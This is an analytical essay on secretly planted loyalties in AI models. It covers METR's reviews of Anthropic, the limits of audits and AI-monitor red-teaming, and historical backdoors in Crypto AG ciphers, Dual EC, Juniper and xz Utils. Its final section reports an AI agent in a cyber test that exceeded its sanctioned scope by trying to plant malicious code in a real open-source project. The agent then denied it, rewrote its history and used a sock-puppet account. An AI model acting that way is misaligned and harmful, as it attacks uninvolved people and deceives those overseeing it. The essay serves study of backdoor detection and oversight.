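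Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are better than silent omission, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR acknowledged that the evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

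The visit turned up a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version described the speed-up in research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company wrote that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR recalculated one of the leading indicators from the private figures and got 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

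Reviewers can catch this kind of discrepancy by comparing two versions of a document and redoing the arithmetic. A loyalty planted in a model would probably not create one, because whoever planted it wouldn't mention it in the private version either.

Anthropic changed the terms on which METR works before either review came out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a six-member METR team access like an employee's. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review earlier and did not have this access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees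 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's conditions for independence mention equity and financial dependence, whereas an accountant would also have to consider friendships and other personal ties. Gyges wrote the essay a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. Giving up the veto meets part of the objection, but Anthropic still chooses which reviewers to let in.

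### Whether anyone has tested for planted loyalties

METR's two reviews concerned misalignment and the speed of research. Neither was a search for a loyalty that somebody had planted.

One of the eight claims in the Risk Report's chapter on misalignment is that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". The argument for it takes up no more than a page, in a chapter of more than sixty. METR's October reviewers had this chapter but worked from the document alone, so they could weigh the claim but not test it.

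No published outside review of a frontier company seems to have tested for a planted loyalty. METR's list of its work up to November 2026 includes no review or test described as a search for one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it examined misalignment in the AI agents they use internally.

The closest work was on monitoring. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and in October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The results are relevant to backdoors, though mostly discouraging, because these systems might also catch a model that tampered with its successor's training.

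Reviewers searching for planted loyalties would also need to be more suspicious of the company. A company that fears its model is misaligned has reason to help reviewers find out. But if the suspect is the company's chief executive, reviewers have to assume that the data, the logs and even the choice of interviewees may be part of the deception. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

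The new access could still help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that embedded evaluators would examine "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. In the audit experiments, the teams that found the hidden objective had both the training data and the weights. If METR's team gets both, and can confirm that the data is complete, it could attempt a similar search on a commercial model.

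### What the US government sees

Governments can demand things that a nonprofit has to ask for, but the United States chose a voluntary arrangement. In June 2026 an executive order called for a framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By then most of the training is over, and an examiner who sees only the finished model faces the same difficulties as the auditors in the experiments. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman note in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that the executive branch classifies its evaluations of frontier models. The public therefore has little means of judging whether officials get weights and training data or can only query the model, and whether they look for hidden loyalties at all.

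Even a thorough examination would leave a gap, because the examiner may be the party to whom the model is secretly loyal. Dillingham and colleagues point out that every institution positioned to evaluate frontier models for the US government belongs to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for a loyalty to China or to an AI company, but none to look for a loyalty to the president. The executive also has considerable leverage over developers through contracts, export licences and competition law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. A company that hoped for faster approval could even make its model favour the executive without being asked.

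Dillingham and colleagues propose that a technical team answerable to Congress audit AI companies. They think companies might welcome this, since a company under pressure to build a secret loyalty into its AI could reply that the auditors would find it. That reply is weak for now because it depends on how good the auditors are. The proposal does little for foreign governments, because Congress and the White House are both American.

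Buyers have another option that needs no access. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy models from several developers and have the models check each other's work. A loyalty planted inside one company would then go undetected only if the rival companies' models missed it. The method is weaker against poisoned public data, because several developers may have collected the same data.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

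Secrecy has an honest defence. If fewer people can reach the data and weights, fewer can tamper with them or steal them. Suppose that one person in a thousand would be willing to plant a backdoor, and that each acts independently. The chance that a project with *n* such insiders has at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 2% for 20 people and 39% for 500. Secrecy also leaves an attacker less to study, the data filters above all. And every reviewer who comes in is one more target. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

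Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Withholding information for commercial reasons may be legitimate, but it does not protect a model's integrity, and readers cannot tell which reason led to a given redaction.

The risk is lower if every alteration needs two willing people. Among 500 insiders, the chance of at least two being willing is about 9%, compared with 39% for at least one, so separation of duties makes a large project much safer. The risk is higher if the person planting the backdoor is in charge. Leaders can give orders to people who would never have acted alone, and in a small, secret project they have fewer people to persuade or deceive.

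Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a similar danger in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He considers a company that builds artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects its leaders to keep this secret for months while they use the system to build stronger ones. Only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He predicts that the leaders would tell the president, partly so that the White House would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo's main fear is misalignment, but he also warns that such a small group could train the system to help it take power.

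He once thought the opposite, that openness would provoke a reckless race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were racing about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would learn what was going on whether or not the American public did. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress more successfully than from Stalin. If he is right, secrecy mostly keeps out the people who might object. This argument applies better to a project's existence than to its model weights, because a spy who knows about the project still has to steal the weights.

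Kokotajlo proposes that developers keep the weights private but disclose what their best internal models can do, publish the argument that these models are safe, and let employees criticise that argument in public. Developers would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner but thinks the extra scrutiny is worth it. One commenter replied that whoever sets an AI's goals will hold the power, however well informed everyone else is.

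Outside reviewers' ability to find hidden overrides is limited mainly by the kind of access they have. Ten thousand researchers who can only question a model might well notice a broad bias, but they could easily miss a narrow loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger's auditors did. A smaller group with access to the training data would probably have a better chance of finding it. The case for secrecy is strongest for limiting who can change the data, and a developer can let more people read it without giving them the ability to change it. Wider read access does give thieves and would-be poisoners more to work with, so the developer would have to choose those readers carefully, and a suspicious government would want to choose some of them itself.

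## Crypto AG and Dual EC: backdoors in encryption that many countries used

Governments faced a similar problem long before AI, when they bought machines to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. A buyer could easily check that a machine encrypted and decrypted text, but few countries had mathematicians who could tell whether its cipher was strong, because the output of a cipher that a foreign intelligence service can break looks just as random. For much of the Cold War, many governments bought their machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, and relied on its reputation.

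### Who owned Crypto AG

Crypto AG belonged to Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer whose portable cipher machine the US Army had used in the Second World War. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* describes an unwritten deal he made in 1951 with his friend William Friedman, an American codebreaker. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, and older, weaker ones to the rest. In return, the Americans would compensate him for the lost sales.

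By 1965 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was designing ciphers for Hagelin's machines that looked strong but could be broken by the NSA. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, Crypto AG advertised one of the first machines with such a cipher as a more secure model, and customers ordered it in large numbers. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs and took half each.

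The BND and the CIA hid their purchase of Crypto AG behind several layers. A holding company in Liechtenstein owned it, and a local law firm fronted for the holding company. The law firm thought the real owner was a German trust company, which thought it was acting for the office that managed the West German government's property. Neither knew about the BND, which passed half the shares to the CIA under a separate memorandum. If anyone asked too many questions, the electronics company Siemens was ready to pose as the owner.

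The BND sold its half of Crypto AG to the CIA in 1993–94 for about $17 million. Dover and Aldrich say the CIA had sole control until 2019, although the company had split up in 2018. American intelligence therefore owned all or part of it for nearly half a century. Dover and Aldrich count more than 120 countries among its customers, while Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, in *Operation Rubicon*, count over sixty. The buyers included Iran, Egypt, Argentina, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and the Vatican, as well as NATO members such as Italy, Spain and Greece.

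The company made strong and weak versions of its ciphers, and its owners decided which customers got each. Press reports in the 1990s suggested that the weak machines sent their secret keys along with the messages. Dover and Aldrich reject this, and Crypto Museum knows of only one model, a voice encryptor, that did anything similar. The other weak machines had ciphers that were weaker than customers believed. The NSA still had to intercept and break each message, but it knew the design and had the computers to do so. The manuals were also suspect, because in 1963 the NSA and CIA agreed to rewrite them to teach different customers different ideas of secure operation.

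By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29% or less. These numbers come from the intelligence services' own histories. Dover and Aldrich find those histories self-congratulatory, but they consider the main story more credible because the Germans wrote their version partly to correct the American one, and the two agree on the essentials.

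### What customers and engineers noticed

Customers were not as gullible as this might suggest. Crypto Museum records a series of complaints, of which these are a selection:

| Date | Who complained | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Italy and Egypt, about an early electronic machine | It fitted a new cipher, which the NSA could still break with more computing |
| 1976 | Syria, about a voice encryptor | An engineer fitted a strong cipher, and the company dismissed him in 1977 |
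| 1979 | Argentina's navy, about the company's best-selling range | It supplied a repair that the NSA had designed |
| 1982 | Argentina, after the Falklands War | It blamed an old voice scrambler and insisted that the digital machines were safe |

When customers found a weakness and asked the supplier to fix it, the supplier usually replaced it with one that was harder to find, so their complaints helped the supplier's owners improve the backdoor.

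Few employees knew who owned Crypto AG, but the better engineers kept finding the backdoors. In 1979, Jürg Spörndli discovered that he could break the company's best-selling range of machines if he knew only 100 characters of a message. Mengia Caflisch designed a data encryptor so strong that the NSA rushed to produce a replacement chip. By then, 50 of the strong machines were too far along the production line to stop, and the owners allowed their sale because the customers were banks. The owners also recruited Kjell Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who knew the secret and was respected enough to reassure customers and colleagues.

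The engineer who helped the Syrians was Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development. In 2020 he told a Swiss newspaper that he had known about the operation all along, had cooperated with it and had left for reasons of conscience. That doesn't fit well with the intelligence services' account, in which he was a disloyal employee and the chief executive sacked him.

The worst damage came from Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman. Iran arrested him in March 1992 and held him for nine months, until the BND secretly provided a million dollars for his bail. Crypto AG then dismissed him, and he told the press that the machines were rigged. The *Baltimore Sun* published much more detail in December 1995. Dover and Aldrich report that by 1996 Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended their contracts.

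Other countries stayed with Crypto AG, and some had already done so through earlier warnings. Replacing a whole diplomatic network was expensive, and nobody could promise that another supplier's machines would be better. Egypt switched to an Austrian firm, but according to Crypto Museum, the BND also controlled that firm at the time. It is unclear whether the BND could weaken the firm's ciphers. Dover and Aldrich also suggest that Argentina may have guessed that the Americans were reading its messages and minded this less than it would have minded Chile reading them. If so, that reasoning failed in 1982, when Britain obtained Argentine messages during the Falklands War.

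### What the Swiss inquiry found

The German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television reported the full story in February 2020, after obtaining a 96-page internal CIA history and the recollections of BND officers. The Swiss parliament's audit delegation (GPDel) opened an inquiry within days.

GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) shows how little earlier investigators established. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development, evidently Frutiger, told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and were having weaknesses built into machines for export. The police consulted the army's signals office, which advised them to obtain a suspect machine from abroad and take it apart. It took until 1982 to find a country willing to help. A year later the signals office reported that it could neither prove the allegation nor finally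 refute it. It had found a discrepancy between the machine's circuits and their description in the user's manual, which was suspicious but didn't show harmful intent.

When Bühler went public, the police investigated again. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe rigging they knew of first-hand. The police also tried to identify the owners, but could trace them only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German money. Their final report, in May 1995, admitted that they had failed. Two years later, at Crypto AG's request, they sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive investigation.

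Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that the CIA and BND owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. It told the police that it had no indication of foreign services behind the company, while it began learning to break the weak ciphers itself. Later it did so with American consent, which is why GPDel holds the Swiss authorities partly responsible. No defence minister learned of any of this until 2019.

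Neutrality and a good reputation were therefore poor evidence that Crypto AG could be trusted. Neutrality was the Swiss state's foreign policy, and a buyer could not infer from it who owned a private company. It also made the company more attractive to own. GPDel points out that a foreign service may want a Swiss firm as cover because other countries expect no threat from Switzerland. Crypto AG's good reputation rested on many satisfied customers, but customers may be satisfied with a weak cipher if they cannot tell it from a strong one.

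Switzerland checked the machines it bought for itself rather than relying on the supplier's reputation. GPDel found that Crypto AG had never supplied the Swiss authorities with weak machines, and it gave much of the credit to the authorities' ability to test and influence the designs. Testing mattered because another Swiss manufacturer did sell the government insecure equipment, and officials had to repair the damage. GPDel concluded that a country needs its own codebreaking skills to check the ciphers it buys, and that Switzerland could be sure only of suppliers based in Switzerland. Most of Crypto AG's customers lacked both codebreaking skills and domestic suppliers.

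Crypto AG was a joint project of two governments, and this restrained them slightly. The BND opposed selling weak machines to allies, while the NSA kept removing NATO members from the list of countries that could buy strong ones. Widman thought shared ownership had kept the partners honest with each other, and he had doubts about what would happen once the CIA became sole owner. A BND officer later said that the Americans then changed some of the ciphers so that Germany could no longer read them. According to the CIA, it kept sharing what it learned. At best, each partner protected the interests it cared about, and neither had the job of protecting the customers.

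### A backdoor that anyone could read about

In the late 1980s, according to Crypto Museum, the NSA was finding it harder to design weak ciphers that would survive academic scrutiny. University researchers had begun to publish on cryptography, and foreign governments were reading their work. This is evidence in favour of openness. But a published design can also contain a backdoor, and the best-known example is Dual EC, a random-number generator.

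Encryption depends on random numbers, because an outsider who can predict them can work out the secret keys made from them. Dual EC produces them using an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a large but finite set of points with a rule for adding any two. If *P* is a point, 2*P* means *P* + *P*, 3*P* means *P* + *P* + *P*, and so on. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator derives a secret number *r* from its internal state and uses it twice:

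*r* × *Q* gives the output

*r* × *P* gives the next internal state

Suppose that somebody knows a number *e* for which *P* = *e* × *Q*. From the output they can recover the point *r* × *Q* and multiply it by *e*:

*e* × (*r* × *Q*) = *r* × (*e* × *Q*) = *r* × *P*

That is the next internal state, from which they can calculate everything the generator will produce afterwards.

In a toy version, 11 steps of *P* on the curve lead back to the start, so 12*P* = *P*. The designer secretly picks the number 4 and publishes *Q* = 4*P*. Then 3*Q* = 12*P* = *P*, so the secret *e* is 3. If *r* is 5, the output is 5*Q* = 20*P* = 9*P*. The designer multiplies this by 3 to get 27*P* = 5*P*, which is the next state.

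On the toy curve anyone could find the 3 by trial and error. A real curve of the usual size has about 10⁷⁷ points, and no published method can find *e* from *P* and *Q* in a practical time on an ordinary computer. But a designer who picks the private number first and calculates *Q* from it can get *e* with almost no extra computation.

The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper has to try 65,536 possibilities, which is trivial for a computer. About half of them correspond to real points on the curve. The eavesdropper also needs to see some raw output. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* notes that this may be available in the random values that security software often sends unencrypted. The same generator may produce the secret keys moments later.

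### The warning of 2007

Dual EC came from the NSA. According to *Dual EC*, Niederhagen's slides for a talk on its history, it appeared in a draft from the American standards body ANSI in June 2004. That same year, the security company RSA made it the default generator in a software toolkit that other companies built into their products. The slides date its inclusion in an international (ISO) standard to 2005 and its publication by NIST, the US government's standards agency, to June 2006, by which time researchers had already pointed out weaknesses. A longer history with the same main title, *Dual EC* (2015), describes the NSA as controlling NIST and ANSI in this matter, and ANSI as controlling ISO, so international adoption may not have been independent confirmation of its security.

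In August 2007, two Microsoft employees, Shumow and Ferguson, warned at the CRYPTO conference that the standard might contain a backdoor. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they pointed out that the standard did not explain where *Q* had come from. To test the attack, they chose a private number, calculated their own *Q* from it and used that *Q* instead of the official one. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's internal state.

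Their slides stated that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor on purpose, only showing that one was possible. A suitable *e* exists for any such pair of points, including a pair chosen innocently. There is a backdoor only if somebody knows *e*, and nobody can discover whether the designer knows it by studying *P* and *Q*. Whether a backdoor existed depended on how the designer had chosen the points some years earlier.

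The published mathematics was consistent with either the presence or absence of a deliberate backdoor, so people's views depended on what they already thought of the NSA. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier wrote in November 2007 that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". An online discussion from the same month, *Is there a backdoor in NIST's SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), includes the argument that this was unfair to the NSA and that a backdoor was unlikely.

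NIST kept Dual EC in the standard, and RSA kept it as the default. Some of the people responsible may have known of the danger for years. Project Bullrun cites December 2013 slides by John Kelsey of NIST, according to which someone first raised the issue in a meeting of X9, the committee that writes ANSI's standards for the financial industry. Many people may read a published document without any of them being obliged to act on it, a problem that also occurs with open-source software.

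The published text contained one more clue. The standard let users mix extra input into the generator, which would have stopped a backdoor from working. In March 2007 NIST revised the standard in a way that removed this obstacle. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* (2014) offers the theory that NIST had added the extra input without knowing about a backdoor, and that the NSA then persuaded it to make the change. It includes a request for NIST to explain what happened. Researchers could raise the question only because both versions of the standard were public.

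Stronger evidence came in September 2013, when newspapers reported on classified documents copied by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The *New York Times* reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. In December Reuters reported that RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC its default generator. RSA denied that it had ever meant to weaken its products. NIST dropped Dual EC from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final standard in 2015.

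Nobody has published the number *e* for the official points. As with Crypto AG, the most persuasive evidence came late, from leaked documents about what people had intended. Outsiders publicly explained how the backdoor would work only 14 months after NIST published Dual EC, but NIST did not tell anyone to stop using it until six years after that.

### How intruders reused the weakness at Juniper

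Only someone who knows *e* can use a backdoor like the one in Dual EC, but somebody else could end the owner's exclusive access by changing the constant *Q*. Crypto AG's weak ciphers were less exclusive. Dover and Aldrich list Britain, France, Israel and the Soviet Union among the countries that benefited from them without owning any part of the company.

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on some of its firewalls. Organisations used the firewalls to guard their networks and encrypt traffic between offices. ScreenOS had contained Dual EC since 2008. Juniper had considered this safe because it used its own *Q* instead of the official one and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator.

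Stephen Checkoway and colleagues compared versions of the software and found that neither precaution had worked. A programming error made the device skip the second generator, so raw output from Dual EC went out over the internet. In 2012, unknown intruders had also replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one. Anyone who knew the secret matching the new *Q* could record a customer's encrypted traffic and read it without breaking into the device.

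The generator already had a place for a backdoor, so the intruders only had to replace one unexplained number with another. The change went unnoticed for about three years. Juniper's first repair restored its old *Q*, which shut out the intruders, but customers still had to trust that nobody held the secret to that number. The company later removed Dual EC altogether.

### Constants that anyone can check

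Shumow and Ferguson had suggested two remedies in 2007. The first was to drop about half of each output instead of 16 bits. For a 256-bit curve, an eavesdropper would then face 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try, instead of 2¹⁶. The second was to generate a new random *Q* for every copy of the generator, so that no single secret would work against all of them.

When a standard needs a fixed constant, its designers can instead derive it by a public procedure. They start from a value that nobody could have rigged, such as the opening digits of π, and put it through a published hash function, which scrambles it unpredictably. They use the result as the coordinate of a point. If no point on the curve has that coordinate, they add one to the starting value and try again. Anyone can repeat these steps and check that they produce the same *Q*. The designers then know no more about *e* than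 anyone else, because they didn't calculate *Q* from a private number they had chosen. An appendix to the NIST standard offered users a way to generate their own points verifiably, but it was optional.

If Juniper had derived its *Q* in this way, a routine check could have exposed the replacement, because repeating the derivation would not have produced the intruders' number. The same check is much harder to do on a large AI model, because it would mean repeating the entire training run that produced the weights, whereas deriving *Q* again takes a fraction of a second.

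Designers who publish their method for generating a constant still have some room to cheat, because they choose the method and its inputs. They could start from π, the square root of 2 or a date, and apply any of several hash functions. This freedom would hardly help with Dual EC, since no realistic number of attempts would produce a *Q* with a known secret. But if, say, one in a million possible values for another constant had a flaw that only the designers knew about, they could privately try a few million reasonable-looking methods and publish one that gave a flawed value. The elliptic curves in NIST's own standards raise a milder form of this worry, because a hash function produced them from starting values that nobody has explained.

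The solution is to choose the method before anyone can see what it produces. Countries that distrust each other can also supply the starting value jointly, as Goldwasser and colleagues proposed for the random numbers used in training. Each country publishes a fingerprint of its own random number and reveals the number only after all the fingerprints are published, so no country can choose its number based on the others. The procedure fails if a country can back out after seeing the other numbers, so every country has to complete it.

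## The xz backdoor: how open-source review failed and how the attack was caught

Unlike the Dual EC standard, which outsiders could read but not change, open-source software lets anyone read the code and propose changes, and a reliable contributor may eventually gain the right to publish official versions. Supporters often argue that this makes the software safer, because if enough people can read a program, somebody will notice what is wrong with it. The programmer Eric Raymond popularised this "many eyes" argument in the 1990s. It faced a serious test in March 2024, when a database developer found a backdoor in xz Utils, a free program for compressing files.

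### Why a compression library affected remote login

Lasse Collin and a few helpers designed the xz compression format between 2005 and 2008. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), it shrinks files to about 70% of the size that the older gzip format does, and Linux developers came to use it widely. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. Debian and Ubuntu are distributions, versions of Linux that bundle thousands of programs by different authors. For most of xz's history, Collin was its only maintainer. He decided which changes to accept and published the releases without pay.

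Administrators log in to Linux servers remotely through a program called OpenSSH, which does not itself use xz. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH to report to systemd, the software that starts and stops a server's other programs. The systemd component they used for this also loaded xz's compression library. Code from a hobby project therefore ran inside the program that controls who can log in to the server. Arch Linux and other distributions that had not modified OpenSSH this way were not exposed.

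The backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands on an affected server without logging in, or log in with any password. Like the secret number behind Dual EC, the key kept other people from using the backdoor.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch, or proposed change, to the xz mailing list on 29 October 2021. It was harmless, and so were the patches that followed. Collin was slow to deal with them, and from April 2022 a newcomer called Jigar Kumar complained about the delay, soon joined by another, Dennis Ens. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathised and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else. By the end of June, Collin was calling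 Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data stolen from websites. They still achieved their purpose, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the official code directly. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases, and that month also arranged to receive the bug reports that Google's automated testing service produced for xz. In June another unknown contributor, Hans Jansen, submitted a small speed improvement, which Collin accepted and the backdoor later relied on. It is still unclear whether Jansen was part of the attack, but in 2024 someone using that name urged Debian to adopt the backdoored version.

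Almost everything Jia Tan did was ordinary maintenance. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) found only eight malicious changes to xz. They also found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than code, reviewed other people's patches competently and answered users' questions. In hindsight, the amount of work Jia Tan took on was suspicious, but Przymus and Durieux concede that keen, honest contributors also take on that much.

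One earlier warning sign went unnoticed at the time. In 2021, the same contributor replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a version that programmers had long considered less safe, according to an account Schneier quotes in *XZ Utils Backdoor*.

### What reviewers of the repository could not see

An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, which records every change and who made it. But Linux distributions often build software from a release package that a maintainer prepares from the repository. The package normally contains extra files that make building easier, so a difference between the package and the repository isn't suspicious in itself.

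Jia Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the release packages. Most of it was in the repository, disguised as sample files for testing the compression program. Such tests require odd and damaged files, and according to a note written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of them had no readable source. The instructions that extracted the hidden code and built it into the library were only in the release packages for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms in *xz backdoor* that these instructions were never in the repository and that the sample files are harmless without them.

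A volunteer could therefore have read every line of source code in the repository without seeing what would trigger the backdoor. Checking signatures would not have helped either, because a digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, and Jia Tan had signed the bad packages as a legitimate maintainer. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) concludes that no signature check at installation would have detected a problem.

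An open AI project could have both weaknesses on a larger scale. Its training data may contain billions of documents that no person has read, and it releases weights from a training run that outsiders did not watch.

### Five weeks from release to discovery

Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and then had to get distributions to adopt it before anyone examined it closely. The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

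| Date in 2024 | Jia Tan and Hans Jansen | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 23–27 February | Jia Tan adds the disguised files, publishes 5.6.0 and asks Fedora to adopt it | Debian adds it to its development version |
| 29 February – 5 March | Jia Tan fixes some genuine bugs | A developer proposes that systemd stop loading xz's library, and systemd accepts; Red Hat's distributions start showing memory errors |
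| 8–9 March | Jia Tan publishes a misleading fix for the errors, then hides the real one in 5.6.1 | |
| 25–28 March | Jansen presses Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and Jia Tan presses Ubuntu | Debian adopts it on 27 March and withdraws it on 28 March, after a private warning |
| 29 March | | The warning becomes public |

The warning came from Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that over several weeks he had noticed remote logins using too much processor time on a development version of Debian, and had also seen some of the memory errors. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz's library and at first suspected Debian's package, but found that the fault came from the xz project itself. Because a maintainer seemed to be involved,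 he reported it to Debian and a private mailing list for distributions instead of to the project. He published his findings the next day.

Debian withdrew the backdoor 33 days after its release. It had reached mainly pre-release versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of nobody who exploited it.

### Whether many eyes worked

Few people were examining xz before the backdoor was discovered. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers in the last stage of the attack. After the discovery, 322 people took part in the project, only five of whom had been active in that stage. Openness also gave Jia Tan a way in, since a stranger could earn control of the project by email without meeting anyone.

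The discovery was also partly luck. The Intercept (2024) wrote that Freund spotted the backdoor inadvertently, and Przymus and Durieux call the discovery lucky. A better-made backdoor might not have slowed logins by half a second. Red Hat's memory errors were another opportunity to catch it, but people believed Jia Tan's false explanation for them.

Luck led Freund to start looking, but he got to the answer because he could examine the library, compare the package with the repository and read the history of changes without anyone's permission. Another engineer, Florian Weimer, isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to identify machines that were probably vulnerable. Freund attached both to his public warning. A customer who noticed slow logins on a closed product could have complained to the supplier, but in this case that would have meant complaining to the attacker,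 as Crypto AG's customers did.

Red Hat wrote that the episode showed the open-source community's strength. Red Hat has an interest in saying so because it sells open-source software, but the quick withdrawal of the compromised versions supports the claim. Openness did little to stop Jia Tan from planting the backdoor, but it helped people remove it much sooner once somebody had a reason to look. A secretly loyal AI model might never give anyone a reason to look, because a disposition planted in its weights need not make it slower.

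### The attacks nobody has found

The xz case is known because somebody caught it, so it cannot show how often such attacks succeed. If people eventually discover a fraction *p* of them, then for each discovered attack there are on average

(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

undiscovered ones. If *p* is 90%, that is about one undiscovered attack for every nine discovered. If *p* is 10%, it is nine for every one. Nobody knows *p*, for open or closed software. Comparing the known cases may even be unfair to open software, since outsiders have a better chance of finding its backdoors and every discovery adds to the count.

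Researchers can test open-source review by submitting bad code on purpose and seeing what reviewers do. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tried this on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that they used two fake accounts to send five patches, one of which was an ordinary bug fix. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

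This is weak evidence that review works. Even if the other four patches were all bad, reviewers who accept half of bad patches would reject all four about one time in 16. Maintainers also reject patches for reasons unrelated to hidden flaws. The kernel has far more reviewers than xz had, and the fake accounts had none of the trust that Jia Tan had earned over years.

The aftermath showed how hard it is to judge a contributor's intentions. In April 2021 the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman thought a later batch of poor patches from the university was another deception and called for a ban. The advisory board concluded that those patches had probably been sincere. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), it took 85 developers to check the university's earlier work. Another reader thought that bad patches would probably go unnoticed if the contributor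 never admitted to them. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Many developers considered the study an experiment on people who had not consented.

### An AI agent tries something similar

In July 2026 an AI agent attacked a real open-source project without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

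In the worst of these incidents, the agent wrongly decided that a real developer's software was a route into the simulated network. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a 34-hour attempt in which the agent submitted a working bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the history of its changes and used a second account to vouch for itself. The maintainer refused the code.

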